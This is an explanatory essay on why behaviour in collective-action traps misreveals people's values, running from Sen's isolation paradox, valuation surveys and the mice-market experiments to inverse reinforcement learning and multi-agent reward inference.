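Suppose a unit saved today yields 3 units for people in the future. A woman values a unit for a future person at 0.2 of a unit for herself, and a unit for someone else alive today at 0.1. If she alone saves one unit, she gives up 1 for a benefit worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to her, so she doesn't save. Now suppose she can vote on a pact that makes 1,000 people, including her, save one unit each. People in the future gain 3,000 units, worth 600 to her. She values what the 1,000 people give up at 1 for her own unit plus 0.1 for each of the other 999, or 100.9, so she votes for the pact.

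| | Worth to her | Cost to her | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving alone | 0.6 | 1 | Refuses |
| Pact between 2 people | 1.2 | 1.1 | Agrees |
| Pact among 1,000 people | 600 | 100.9 | Agrees |

Her values are the same in all three rows. An observer who saw only the first row could correctly infer that she counts a future person's unit at less than a third of her own, but would be wrong to infer that she opposes saving more for the future. Sen's original example made the same point with two people and with benefits and costs that were closer together. *Discussion on the Social Rate of Discount* (Karbowski, 2016) recounts that the saver counted a future unit at 0.3 and a contemporary's at 0.7. Saving alone was therefore worth 0.9 to her against a cost of 1, and a pact with one other person was worth 1.8 against a cost of 1.7.

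Sen called this the isolation paradox. The woman would most like to spend her unit while the other 999 save theirs, because her own saving is worth only 0.6 to her whatever they do. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), Sen distinguished this from an assurance problem, in which people would gladly save if they knew others would. Karbowski reads the economists William Baumol and Gordon Tullock as describing the assurance problem. If they were right, a government could solve it by convincing people that others were saving. In Sen's version, the government would have to compel them to save by taxing everyone and investing the money.

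The two decisions imply very different discount rates. Acting alone, the woman would save only if each unit returned more than 5, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. She would vote for the pact if each unit returned slightly more than 0.5. If the benefits arrive after 20 years, an economist would calculate a discount rate of about 8.4 per cent a year from her saving and about −3.4 per cent from her vote.

### When the gap closes

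A negative rate means she would vote to give up a unit now so that future people could have little more than half a unit. This follows from assuming that she cares twice as much about future strangers as about strangers today, which is odd, especially if future people will be richer.

Economists have replied to Sen and Marglin that the gap disappears under two conditions. The saver's own heirs must receive the whole return on her savings, and she must value other people's heirs relative to those people as she values her own heirs relative to herself. Suppose she counts a unit for herself as 1, for her own heirs as 0.3, for a contemporary as 0.1 and for a contemporary's heirs as 0.03. This meets the second condition, because heirs count three tenths as much as their parents in each family.

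If a unit saved returns 3, saving alone is worth 0.9 to her and costs 1. The pact is worth about 90.8 to her, counting 0.9 for her own heirs and 0.09 for the heirs of each of the other 999 people, but it costs 100.9, so she refuses both. If the return rises to 4, saving alone is worth 1.2 and the pact about 121.1, so she accepts both. Her private saving and her vote now imply the same discount rate, and a government could use either.

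The gap reopens if one of the conditions fails. Suppose the return is 4, but taxes and wages pass half of it to other people's heirs. Saving on her own is then worth only 0.6 for her own heirs and 0.06 for the others, so she doesn't save. The pact is still worth 121.1, because her heirs get back from other families' savings what they lose from hers. In any country with taxes, the first condition is at best roughly true.

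Nesje (2022), in *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism*, doubts the second. People might care about the next generation as such, for instance because they want to leave a habitable planet, and would then care more about other families' children than about other families' parents. He models families who save only for their own children. Suppose each family puts a weight of 0.3 on its own children's welfare and 0.1 on the welfare of all other families' children together. If the families decided together, each would save 40 per cent of its wealth, the sum of the two weights. When there are many families and each decides for itself, each saves barely more than 30 per cent, because it can't affect what happens to other families' children. An economist who inferred the families' concern for the next generation from their savings would therefore miss the 0.1.

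Nesje applies this to the economist William Nordhaus, who took a rate of 1.5 per cent from market behaviour in his work on climate change. If people's concern for other families' children adds 10 per cent to the concern that shows in their saving, the rate should be 1.2 per cent. If it adds 20 per cent, the rate should be 0.9 per cent, which would raise the weight on people's welfare a century from now by 81 per cent. The 10 and 20 per cent are illustrations. By Nesje's argument, nobody could measure these figures from saving, so a government would have to estimate them from surveys, experiments or votes.

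There are other grounds for choosing a discount rate. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* (Robinson, 1990) reports that some analysts think a democracy should follow its citizens' preferences and so discount as they do in private life. The saving problem undermines the case for copying their private rate, since the same citizens might vote for a lower one. Other analysts think public projects should earn as much as private investments, and they have a point even if saving is a trap. If the tax for a sea wall displaces a private investment that would have left future people better off than the wall does, building the wall harms the people it is meant to help.

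Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, questions whether a government needs to know how much people care about their descendants. In her model, the government counts the welfare of future generations directly. If it gives them enough weight, people's concern for their descendants has almost no effect on which policy is best. Counting future people directly is an ethical choice, and a government that wanted only to carry out the wishes of people alive today would still have to work out what those wishes are.

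### What dangerous jobs pay

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $400 a year for work that raises each one's annual risk of dying by one in 10,000. On average, one more of them will die each year, and together they receive $4 million. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and governments use it to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost.

Robert Frank and Cass Sunstein argued in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (2001) that such figures are too low because workers compete for relative income. As with hockey helmets, a worker might refuse to give up $500 for safety if he were the only one doing so, because he would fall behind other workers, but willingly give it up if a rule made everyone do the same.

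Frank and Sunstein proposed that the American government raise the value it placed on preventing a death from about $4 million to between $4.7 million and $7 million. At the old value, a rule that would prevent ten deaths a year and cost $50 million has benefits of $40 million, so the government should reject it. The rule would still fail at the bottom of the proposed range, where its benefits are $47 million, but it would pass at the top, where they are $70 million.

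Thomas Kniesner and W. Kip Viscusi replied in *Why Relative Economic Position Does Not Matter* (2003) that agencies should not change their figures, because concern for relative position is unlikely to have much effect on how much people value job safety.

If people compare incomes more than they compare safety, the logic of the trap supports Frank and Sunstein on the direction of the error, but not on any particular number. A mining safety rule leaves miners' relative position unchanged if they compare their pay with that of other miners, but if they compare it with the pay of office workers, whom the rule doesn't affect, they fall behind just as they would by acting alone. Wage data can't show which comparison matters, since each worker in the data chose a job individually. A better test would be to ask workers how much pay they would give up to make only their own job safer and how much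 they would give up if every job became safer, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with students and TikTok.

Wages for dangerous work have other weaknesses as evidence of what people value. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) points out that dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in ways that economists can't observe, so part of the extra pay may be for something other than the risk. The people who take these jobs may also mind danger less than most. And the method assumes that workers can judge a tiny change in their chance of dying, which people generally do badly.

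### Choosing between whole lives

Researchers have recently asked people about longer life directly. *Living Large or Long* (Luttmer, 2024) describes a survey that avoids questions about small risks by having people choose between life stories. Abdel Haq and colleagues report some of its results. Each story follows one person from work and family to death in three to five paragraphs. The researchers wrote 28 stories, then varied the income and the age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. Americans read two stories at a time and said which life they would prefer for themselves. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

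Because the researchers set income and lifespan at random, they could estimate how much income people would trade for extra years without the result being skewed by long-lived characters also having nicer jobs. People's choices responded clearly to income, length of life and hardship at work, but not measurably to a sentence saying that the character had been in good health before any final illness. Most people presumably care about good health, so the lack of response to one line in a long story is poor evidence that people don't care about what it describes.

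The answers were also noisy. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74 per cent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random in about 30 per cent of cases. Random answers weaken the apparent effects of income and longevity by the same proportion, so the rate at which people trade one for the other, which is used to value longer life, stays the same. The noise is a much bigger problem for working out what a particular person prefers.

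In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) asked 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries about a related trade-off. The average and median answers both implied that people would accept at most about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. By that standard, a policy that caused three years of poverty for every year of life it saved would do more harm than good.

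These surveys avoid the problems of judging small risks and of comparing jobs that differ in other ways, but not the problem that Frank and Sunstein raised. Someone choosing between a long life on $60,000 a year and a shorter one on $80,000 may imagine that everyone else's income stays the same, and may pick the higher income partly to keep up with them. To find out what she would want from a policy that affected everyone, researchers would also have to tell her what happened to other people's incomes and lifespans.

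### Surveys in place of markets

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off the coast of Alaska. Most Americans would never visit that coast, so nothing they bought showed what it was worth to them. Economists working for the state used contingent valuation, a method in which researchers describe a possible change and ask people what they would pay for it. Richard Carson and his colleagues estimated that the median household would make a one-time payment of about $31 to prevent another such spill, or about $2.8 billion across all the households they counted.

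The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could be trusted. In 1993 the panel concluded that a careful survey could be reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point in assessing damages. It recommended that researchers describe a specific programme, state its cost to each household, ask for a yes or no vote, and remind people that paying would leave them less money for other things.

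The vote matters because it turns the survey into a binding collective choice, at least in people's imaginations. Someone who values the coast at $31 might give nothing to a voluntary fund, because her gift would make no difference. If the question is whether every household should pay $20, she should vote yes, and she can't gain by understating her interest, as Samuelson feared people would. But she has to believe that the result might affect what she pays, because if she thinks the oil company will pay, she can vote yes at any price.

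People also tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do. James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005) and found that the median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35. They included only studies that used the same method to measure both, which matters for public goods because someone could sincerely vote for a $20 tax and still refuse to donate $20. A researcher who compared her survey vote with her donation would mistake the effect of the collective-action trap for exaggeration. Dividing $31 by 1.35 gives about $23, but this is a rough correction because the ratio varied widely between studies.

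It is harder to correct for people who ignore how much they are getting for their money. William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If these were prices, each bird would be worth about 90 times as much to the first group as to the last. More likely, people were expressing how strongly they supported protecting birds, and gave a dollar amount because the survey asked for one.

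### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) that people choose differently as consumers, who pursue what they want for themselves, than as citizens, who judge what their community should do. He told his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California's Sierra Nevada. Few wanted to hike there, but many said they would go if Disney built the resort. Yet almost all of them said the government should not allow it.

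An economist can explain the students' answers without giving them two roles. A student decides whether to visit only after the resort exists, when staying away would not bring the wild valley back. She could rank a wild valley first, a resort that she visits second and a resort that she avoids third. Both of her answers follow from that ranking, but a forecast of ticket sales would show only that she prefers visiting the resort to avoiding it.

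Sagoff would object that this treats her opposition as one more thing she wants. If she thinks it is wrong to destroy the valley, she is making a claim that other people can dispute with reasons, and how much she would pay doesn't affect whether she is right. A court doesn't decide a case by asking what each juror would pay for a conviction. On this view, analysts who use contingent valuation surveys repeat the mistake of using market prices, because they ask citizens a question meant for consumers. Some people refuse to name any price in these surveys, and analysts who drop their answers as invalid may be excluding the people who care most.

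The cookie experiment gives Sagoff some support, since a trap should make the gap between votes and purchases wider in larger groups, and it was not. The two accounts also differ on how votes should respond to cost. If the students were only ranking outcomes, many should stop voting to protect the valley once it costs them enough, and researchers could use a survey to estimate roughly how much that is. If they were judging what is right, their votes should change less with the price, but they might still change. A citizen who thinks it wrong to build in the valley may also think it wrong to close a hospital, and a government that can't afford to prevent both has to ask her which matters more.

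## Whether a trap changes what people value

The drivers, voters and app users in the earlier examples kept their values while a trap gave them reason to act against those values. Years in a trap might change what people care about, so that they come to want what they can get. Or they may go on wanting something else and hide it. The group's values may also shift without anyone changing their mind, if people who act on the value the trap penalizes drop out and those who hold the value it rewards remain.

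### Wanting what one can get

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable and used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust, usually without noticing, to what they can have. This kind of adjustment differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning. A villager who moves to a city and comes to prefer it may have learned what cities are like, or may have got used to living there. If he moves back and soon prefers the village again, habit is the more likely explanation, because he still knows what he learned in the city.

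In a trap, no one can bring about full cooperation alone, so it is out of each person's reach, like the grapes in the fable. Suppose that after some years the two loud neighbours with the thin wall hardly mind the noise. Each now gains only 0.5 from the other's quiet, down from 2, but still loses 1 by turning the music down. They are no longer in a trap, because both would be worse off if both were quiet. They still play music exactly as before, so someone listening could not tell that anything had changed.

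A vote on a quiet hour would not reveal it either, because both neighbours would now sincerely vote no. A binding vote measures what people want at the time, including any wants they have adapted to the trap. If the building imposed the quiet hour anyway and both neighbours came to like it, they might have wanted quiet all along, or they might have adapted again.

Elster's discussion of freedom suggests a better test. If a person was free to have something and still didn't want it, a lack of alternatives can't explain why. A neighbour who turns down an equally good flat in a quiet building at the same rent probably likes noise, or at least doesn't mind it. One who has never had such an offer may have adapted to the noise.

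### Hiding what one wants

People sometimes misstate what they want because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran called "preference falsification." One of his main examples in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) was communist Eastern Europe, where many people supported the government in public and disliked it in private. Each person's silence made the government look more popular, which gave others a reason to stay silent.

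A version of his model with ten people shows how public opinion can change suddenly when private opinion hasn't. Suppose all ten oppose the government. One will say so whatever the others do, two will say so once two others have, and the remaining seven need 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others respectively. The first person speaks up and nobody follows. If one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she speaks too. The next person then has the two he needs, and so on until all ten have spoken. Public opposition has grown from one person to ten, although nobody likes the government any less.

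After such a collapse, people also have a reason to exaggerate how much they opposed the old order, so their later accounts are weak evidence of what they had wanted.

The blogger Scott Alexander imagined an extreme case in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on how people end up with outcomes none of them want. Everyone in his imaginary country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day. If anyone refuses, speaks against the rule or fails to enforce it, the other citizens must kill that person. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it because they expect the others to enforce it.

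Nintil replies that real people have families. Someone could admit over dinner that the system is absurd, and relatives who agreed would be very unlikely to kill her. Each of them could then tell a trusted friend, and the rule would gradually lose its force. Nintil grants that this might fail in religious sects or in a country like North Korea, where the authorities control what people know and many may see nothing wrong with the system.

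This is a good reason to doubt that hidden opposition usually lasts forever, but private talk helps only if learning that others agree removes the reason to comply. If the students who dislike TikTok all told each other so, they could leave together if they were in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still do better by staying on the app.

### Competition that removes a value

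Much of Alexander's essay is about competition. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Every farm without a filter pollutes the lake and lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If no farm has a filter, they all earn nothing, and if every farm has one, each earns $700 a month.

The first farmer to disconnect his filter earns $999 a month, while the others earn $699. A farmer who keeps her filter out of concern for the lake is slightly worse off but can still make a living. Once more than 700 farms pollute, she loses money every month. If the other 999 all pollute, she loses $299 a month while they make $1 each. She will probably have to sell her farm, perhaps to someone who cares less about the lake.

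Alexander thinks the same thing happens in any sufficiently intense competition. Some people sacrifice something they value to get ahead, and the rest must do the same or lose their place. In the end the competitors are about level again, but the thing they valued is gone. He stresses that this can happen without business owners being greedy, since an owner might want to pay higher wages but know that a cheaper rival would then put him out of business.

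The kind owner who pays low wages has kept his values and stayed in business, whereas the farmer who sold up kept hers and left. An observer would see the same low wages or dirty lake whether the people with those values had stayed or gone. Competition removes people for what they do, whatever they think about it. A farmer who loves the lake but disconnects her filter stays in business as easily as one who doesn't care about it. Competition therefore makes a value rarer only if the people who hold it act on it, or leave because they can't bear to act against it.

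Alexander lists four things that limit such competition: spare resources, physical limits on how far people can go, the need to please customers or voters, and coordination. He thinks only coordination might last. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz accepts much of the theory but thinks it describes the present world badly. He reviews Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that people often escape the trap. Growers don't keep putting poison in coffee, few employers pay only the minimum wage, and most communities get most people to do their share.

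In *Perfect Competition*, the next post in the series, he gives a reason. Perfect competition would destroy everything except what people were competing over, but it requires conditions that never all hold at once, including identical products, full information, and free entry and exit. Since people still have things they value, competition must be imperfect. When he searched for an example of perfect competition, the top result was farmers' markets, which he had already used as an example of very imperfect competition. He accepts that some industries come close to perfect competition or are even harsher. Airlines and ride-hailing firms have at times invested heavily in the hope of later profits, then found that they could neither make money nor leave the market cheaply.

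Mowshowitz also argues that expecting ruthless competition can help create it. People who believe that any competitor who holds back will fail may stop holding back before anyone forces them to. Their actions would then reflect a belief about competition more than a change in their values. He makes a stronger claim, which he says he hasn't yet justified, that people give up what they value mostly so that others will see them do it. If he is right, this behavior would be closer to Kuran's preference falsification than to the loss of a value.

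Nintil makes the related point that firms have to satisfy workers and shareholders as well as customers. A company that demands very long hours will eventually run out of people willing to work them. Competitors can also agree to stop competing, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did when they merged in 2000. Before the merger, PayPal's staff had often worked 100-hour weeks. *Moloch*, another reply to Alexander, discusses whether a competitor can win by doing extremely well at one thing or needs a minimum level of several qualities. If a political campaign needs some substance as well as a good appearance, it can't sacrifice all its substance.

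How far a value declines also depends on who replaces the people who leave. Suppose half of all firms avoid a harmful practice because their owners object to it, and the number of such firms falls by 5 per cent a year relative to the rest. After fifty years, only about 7 per cent of firms would still avoid it. But if newcomers replace a tenth of all firms every year, and half of the newcomers object to the practice, the share levels off at about 39 per cent. Careless firms have the same advantage in both cases, but in the second, new owners keep arriving with values they formed elsewhere.

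The replies are a convincing argument that ruin isn't inevitable, but they are mostly about outcomes rather than what people value. Unpoisoned coffee is poor evidence that growers care about their customers, since the growers may only fear a lawsuit. Nintil concludes too much too quickly from bad outcomes when he suggests that wages are low because sweatshop owners seem not to care much about their workers, rather than because of a failure to coordinate. Both could be true. If owners who cared paid more and went bankrupt, competition would leave only the indifferent ones.

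### When the environment explains the behaviour

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn questioned whether theories of rational choice have to describe people's psychology. According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), they accept that such theories can do this but think another reading works better in some settings. Where people's positions leave them little room to choose, an analyst can attribute interests to them based on those positions and explain their actions by the constraints they face.

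Two bakers work in a town with many bakeries and tiny profits. One wants to be rich, and the other wants to feed the poor. Bread costs them $2 a loaf to make, and customers can get it anywhere for $2.05. Either baker would lose her customers if she charged $2.50 and go bankrupt if she charged $1.50, so both charge $2.05. An economist can predict that price without knowing anything about the bakers, so we can't learn anything about them from it.

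Satz and Ferejohn thought this was part of the reason economists have explained firms better than shoppers, and political scientists have explained parties better than voters. A party loses power if it ignores what wins elections, but a voter can ignore her own interests and remain a voter, so an analyst has to know something about her to explain what she does.

Their argument implies that a model of self-interest would predict behaviour in a highly competitive market just as well if everyone were generous, so the model's accuracy there doesn't show that people are selfish. Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander therefore also matters for inferring values, because imperfect competition leaves people some choice. If the second baker had no nearby rivals and made 40 cents a loaf, she could afford to give bread away, and whether she did would be some evidence of what she valued.

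### Mice and markets

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech claimed in 2013 that markets erode moral values. Their experiment used leftover lab mice that would otherwise have died. Participants watched a video of mice dying from gas, then made choices that decided whether real mice lived. The experimenters bought and cared for the mice that participants spared.

Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) describes an experiment in which some participants chose alone between 10 euros and the life of a mouse. Others bargained in pairs over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. There was also a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers. Of the participants who chose alone, 46 per cent accepted the 10 euros. In the pairs, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to take 10 euros or less, as were about 76 per cent of sellers in the larger market.

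Falk suggested in the press release *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) that traders can excuse themselves by thinking, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." This could have been true for sellers in the larger market, where nine sellers had one mouse each and there were only seven buyers. If all the buyers and at least seven of the other eight sellers were willing to trade, a seller who refused would have saved her own mouse, but another seller's would have died in its place. Someone who cared deeply about mice could then have sold hers without making the outcome worse, so her sale would show very little about her values.

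The excuse that the mouse would die anyway was false in the pairs, because either person could save it by refusing. Yet most of the increase in people taking the money had already appeared in the pairs, and the larger market added only about four percentage points. Something else must explain why so many people in the pairs took the money. Szech mentioned sharing guilt, which two people can do even when neither is replaceable. The sharp fall in prices in the larger market doesn't by itself show that people valued mice less, because nine sellers competing for seven buyers would push the price down anyway.

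Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the claim was unfounded and that the results should be read the opposite way. They objected that the experiment's market presented two people dividing a sum of money as a buyer and a seller. A response in *Libertarian Papers*, also titled *Morals and Markets*, argued that moral erosion is difficult, if not impossible, to define and measure in a laboratory.

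### One round or ten

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) noticed in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* that the people who chose alone in Falk and Szech's experiment chose once, while the pairs bargained for ten rounds. Either the bargaining or the repetition could have caused the difference between the groups.

A new experiment in Zurich varied bargaining and repetition separately. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, or leave the money and have the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In the bargaining version, two people had three minutes to agree on how to divide the 20 francs, and any agreement cancelled the donation. In the individual version, one person decided which divisions to accept between herself and a passive partner. Some participants did this once. Others did it ten times, and the experimenters picked one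 of the ten rounds at random to count.

The next table shows the share of people willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less. Those who played ten rounds could name a different price each time, so Bartling and colleagues classified them first by their lowest price and then by their median price.

| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest price | Ten rounds, median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
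| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

When Bartling and colleagues compared a single decision with ten rounds of bargaining, as Falk and Szech had done, they found almost the same gap. But when the number of rounds was equal, bargaining made no clear difference. They concluded that repeated play, rather than the market, had eroded moral values.

Even this may overstate what happened. If people are classified by their lowest price, someone who asks for 15 francs in nine rounds and accepts 10 in the other counts as willing to take 10, so more rounds give people more chances to look selfish. Using the median instead reduces this problem, and some of the increase remains. But if repetition had gradually worn down people's values, the share taking the money should have risen between the first round and the last, and it stayed roughly level throughout.

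Bartling and colleagues examined the 98 people who decided alone ten times. Of these, 41 named the same price in every round, and 41.5 per cent of them would take 10 francs or less, almost the same share as in the one-round version. The other 57 changed their price at least once. Of these, 89.5 per cent would take 10 francs or less judged by their lowest price, and 42.1 per cent judged by their highest. One interpretation is that they kept a moral standard but allowed themselves exceptions. A person who has turned down the money in one round may feel entitled to take it in another, which psychologists call moral licensing.

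Bartling and colleagues don't treat this analysis as conclusive, and the last comparison is also biased. The highest of ten prices makes people look less selfish than a typical choice would, just as the lowest makes them look more selfish. Still, the pattern is more consistent with people varying their choices than with people having stopped caring.

In a separate group, 61 of 62 participants said that most people would call it inappropriate to take 20 francs and cancel the donation. Yet about 62 per cent of those who decided alone, and only once, were willing to cancel it for 20 francs or less. Many of them probably knew that others would disapprove. Bartling and colleagues measure a person's moral values by the price she accepts, but people can hold a standard and still fall short of it when offered money.

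Bartling and colleagues don't claim that markets never erode values. A session lasted an hour or an hour and a half, too short for people to adapt to a way of life, and nobody lost her livelihood by choosing the donation. Studies that compare whole societies cover much longer periods. One that Bartling and colleagues mention found that people in societies more integrated into markets showed more concern for fairness, but this correlation can't show which caused the other.

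### Evidence of a change in values

To find out whether a trap has changed people's values, a researcher has to measure those values when the trap no longer gives people a reason to defect. After ten rounds of bargaining, for example, the experimenters could have asked each participant to make one final decision alone. If about 41 per cent had taken 10 francs or less, the repetition would have affected only what people did during the game. If 70 per cent had still taken 10 francs or less, and had done so again a month later, their values might have changed, though habit could also explain the result.

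The different processes should leave different traces.

| What the trap changed | Her secret vote on ending it | When cooperating no longer requires a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Only what she does | In favour | She cooperates |
| What she wants | Against | She may come to want the old outcome again |
| What she admits to wanting | In favour, even if she opposes it in public | She cooperates once it is safe to be seen doing so |
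| Who is left in the group | Against | She has no wish to cooperate and never had one |

Someone whose wants have adapted may vote the same way as someone who never cared, so a researcher can't tell them apart by their votes alone, but could by following the same people over time. If a fish farmer used to want a clean lake and no longer does, her preferences have changed, and her reasons may show whether her values have too. She might say she has learned that the pollution is harmless, or that she still cares about the lake but has given up hoping for a clean one. There would be good evidence that she had lost the value itself only if she no longer counted the state of the lake as a reason for anything.

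If the current farmers never wanted a clean lake, the change may have happened because other farmers left. The researcher would then have to find the farmers who left and ask why they sold their farms.

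## Learning human values from behaviour with algorithms

Some computer programs infer what people want from their behaviour and act on those inferences. Engineers build them because it is hard to write down everything a person cares about, even for a task as ordinary as driving. Many of these programs use inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward after each act and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of algorithms that observe behaviour and infer the rewards that would explain it.

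### From acts to goals

In outline, the program does the following:

1. It records what a person did and what else she could have done.
2. It starts with a guess about how much each result is worth to her.
3. It calculates how likely her recorded acts would be if the guess were right.
4. It adjusts the guess until the recorded acts are as likely as possible.

The third step needs an assumption about how people choose. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises. Under this assumption, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(*β* × value), where *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. For two options and *β* = 1, the formula gives these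 probabilities.

| How much more the better act is worth | Probability that she chooses it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The program reads the table from right to left. If a woman drives to work on 73 mornings out of 100 and takes the bus the other 27, it infers that driving is worth 1 more to her than the bus. It learns only the difference, so values of 1 and 0 fit her choices as well as 11 and 10. In longer tasks, the value of an act includes the later rewards it makes possible. A detour to a petrol station, for example, makes sense only as part of the whole trip.

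Engineers also use this formula to train chatbots on people's judgments about which of two answers is better.

### A learner in control of both moves

Suppose Row plays the standard prisoner's dilemma 100 times, with a new partner each time, and defects 73 times. A program that treats her partners as part of the environment, like the weather, infers that defecting is worth 1 more to her than cooperating. This is correct, because she gains 1 by defecting whatever her partner does. The program will also predict her next move well.

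The program then studies Column and gets the same result. Now an engineer gives it control of both moves and tells it to maximize the two players' total reward. The program counts cooperating as 0 and defecting as 1.

| Moves | Total of the learned rewards | Total of the true payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 6 |
| One defects | 1 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 4 |

The program picks mutual defection, with a true total of 4, over mutual cooperation, with a true total of 6. Its ranking is the exact reverse of the right one. Choosing mutual defection is a mistake even without adding up different people's payoffs, because each player ends up with 2 instead of 3. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the program would still have no estimate of what Row gains when Column cooperates.

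In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) analysed a program that infers each player's rewards separately while holding the other players' behaviour fixed. They proved that the observed play is an equilibrium, or close to one, under the rewards the program learns, so the method passes a standard test. But a reward learned this way can't depend on what anyone else does. Fu and colleagues compare learning such a reward to recovering a single row of the payoff table.

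They demonstrated the problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if neither does, they crash and lose 10 each. The program analyzed a record in which the first driver swerved and the second went straight. It assigned the first driver a reward of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, and the second −0.233 for swerving and 0.267 for going straight.

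These rewards reproduce the drivers' behaviour perfectly, but they describe two people who each like what they are doing, with no conflict between them. The learned rewards give a crash a total value of 0.022, the same as both drivers swerving. The true totals are −20 for a crash and 0 for both swerving.

Such errors may do no harm while people keep to their habits. A navigation app that learned from commuters would advise one of them well, because she does prefer driving given the current traffic and bus service. But if the same app controlled a whole city's transport, it might put everyone in a car.

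### Modelling all the players at once

Other researchers infer the goals of all the players together. Fu and colleagues recount that Kevin Waugh and colleagues in 2011 and Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers in 2015 looked for payoffs that would make the observed moves a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players may follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and none gains by ignoring it. In 2019, Yu and colleagues published a method for games that unfold over time, but it requires a game with only one equilibrium, and assurance games usually have more than one.

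A program that models both players still learns little if Row and Column defect every time. Their payoffs for mutual cooperation could be anything, so their choices fit the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game, and the harmless game between neighbours with a soundproof wall.

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) points out that in the extreme case where every outcome is worth zero to everyone, any behaviour fits, because nobody can gain by switching. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) therefore estimates the entire set of payoffs that fit two players' moves, which is less satisfying than a single answer but safer. An engineer who saw that the set left the value of mutual cooperation open could make the program ask the players about it before it fixed both their moves.

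People who sometimes choose the worse option reveal more about their values than people who always choose the better one, because how often they do so shows how close the options are in value to them. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study such players in games where a leader commits to a plan and a follower responds. In their main application, rangers plan patrols and poachers decide where to hunt. If the rangers patrol the north every day and the poachers mostly hunt in the south, the poachers may like the south, or they may be avoiding the rangers.

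Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who observes responses to only one fixed plan cannot be guaranteed better than even odds of finding a nearly ideal plan, however many observations are made. They propose that the leader vary the plan, choosing patrols that should reveal the most about the poachers. The guaranteed limit on the leader's remaining loss then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many.

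Even these experiments can't measure payoffs that the poachers' own choices don't affect, such as a loss they suffer whenever the rangers enter the park, no matter where the poachers hunt. The rangers can plan good patrols without knowing the size of this loss. But in a collective-action trap, a program would need to know the size of such payoffs to tell whether everyone would be better off cooperating.

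Two other recent papers avoid part of this difficulty by studying zero-sum games, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which an observer can identify the rewards behind noisy equilibrium play. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) tries to estimate the players' rewards and their degree of rationality together. In a zero-sum game, Column's moves are evidence of what Row has at stake, because whatever is good for Column is bad for Row. But no outcome of such a game can be better for both players than another, so the game can't be a collective-action trap.

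### Shared features of outcomes

A program can learn more if it assumes that people care about features of outcomes that also occur in other situations. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) treats the value of an outcome as a weighted sum of known features and estimates the weights for each player. In traffic, the features might be travel time and collision risk. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) fits one set of weights to many different situations and allows for players who are only roughly in equilibrium.

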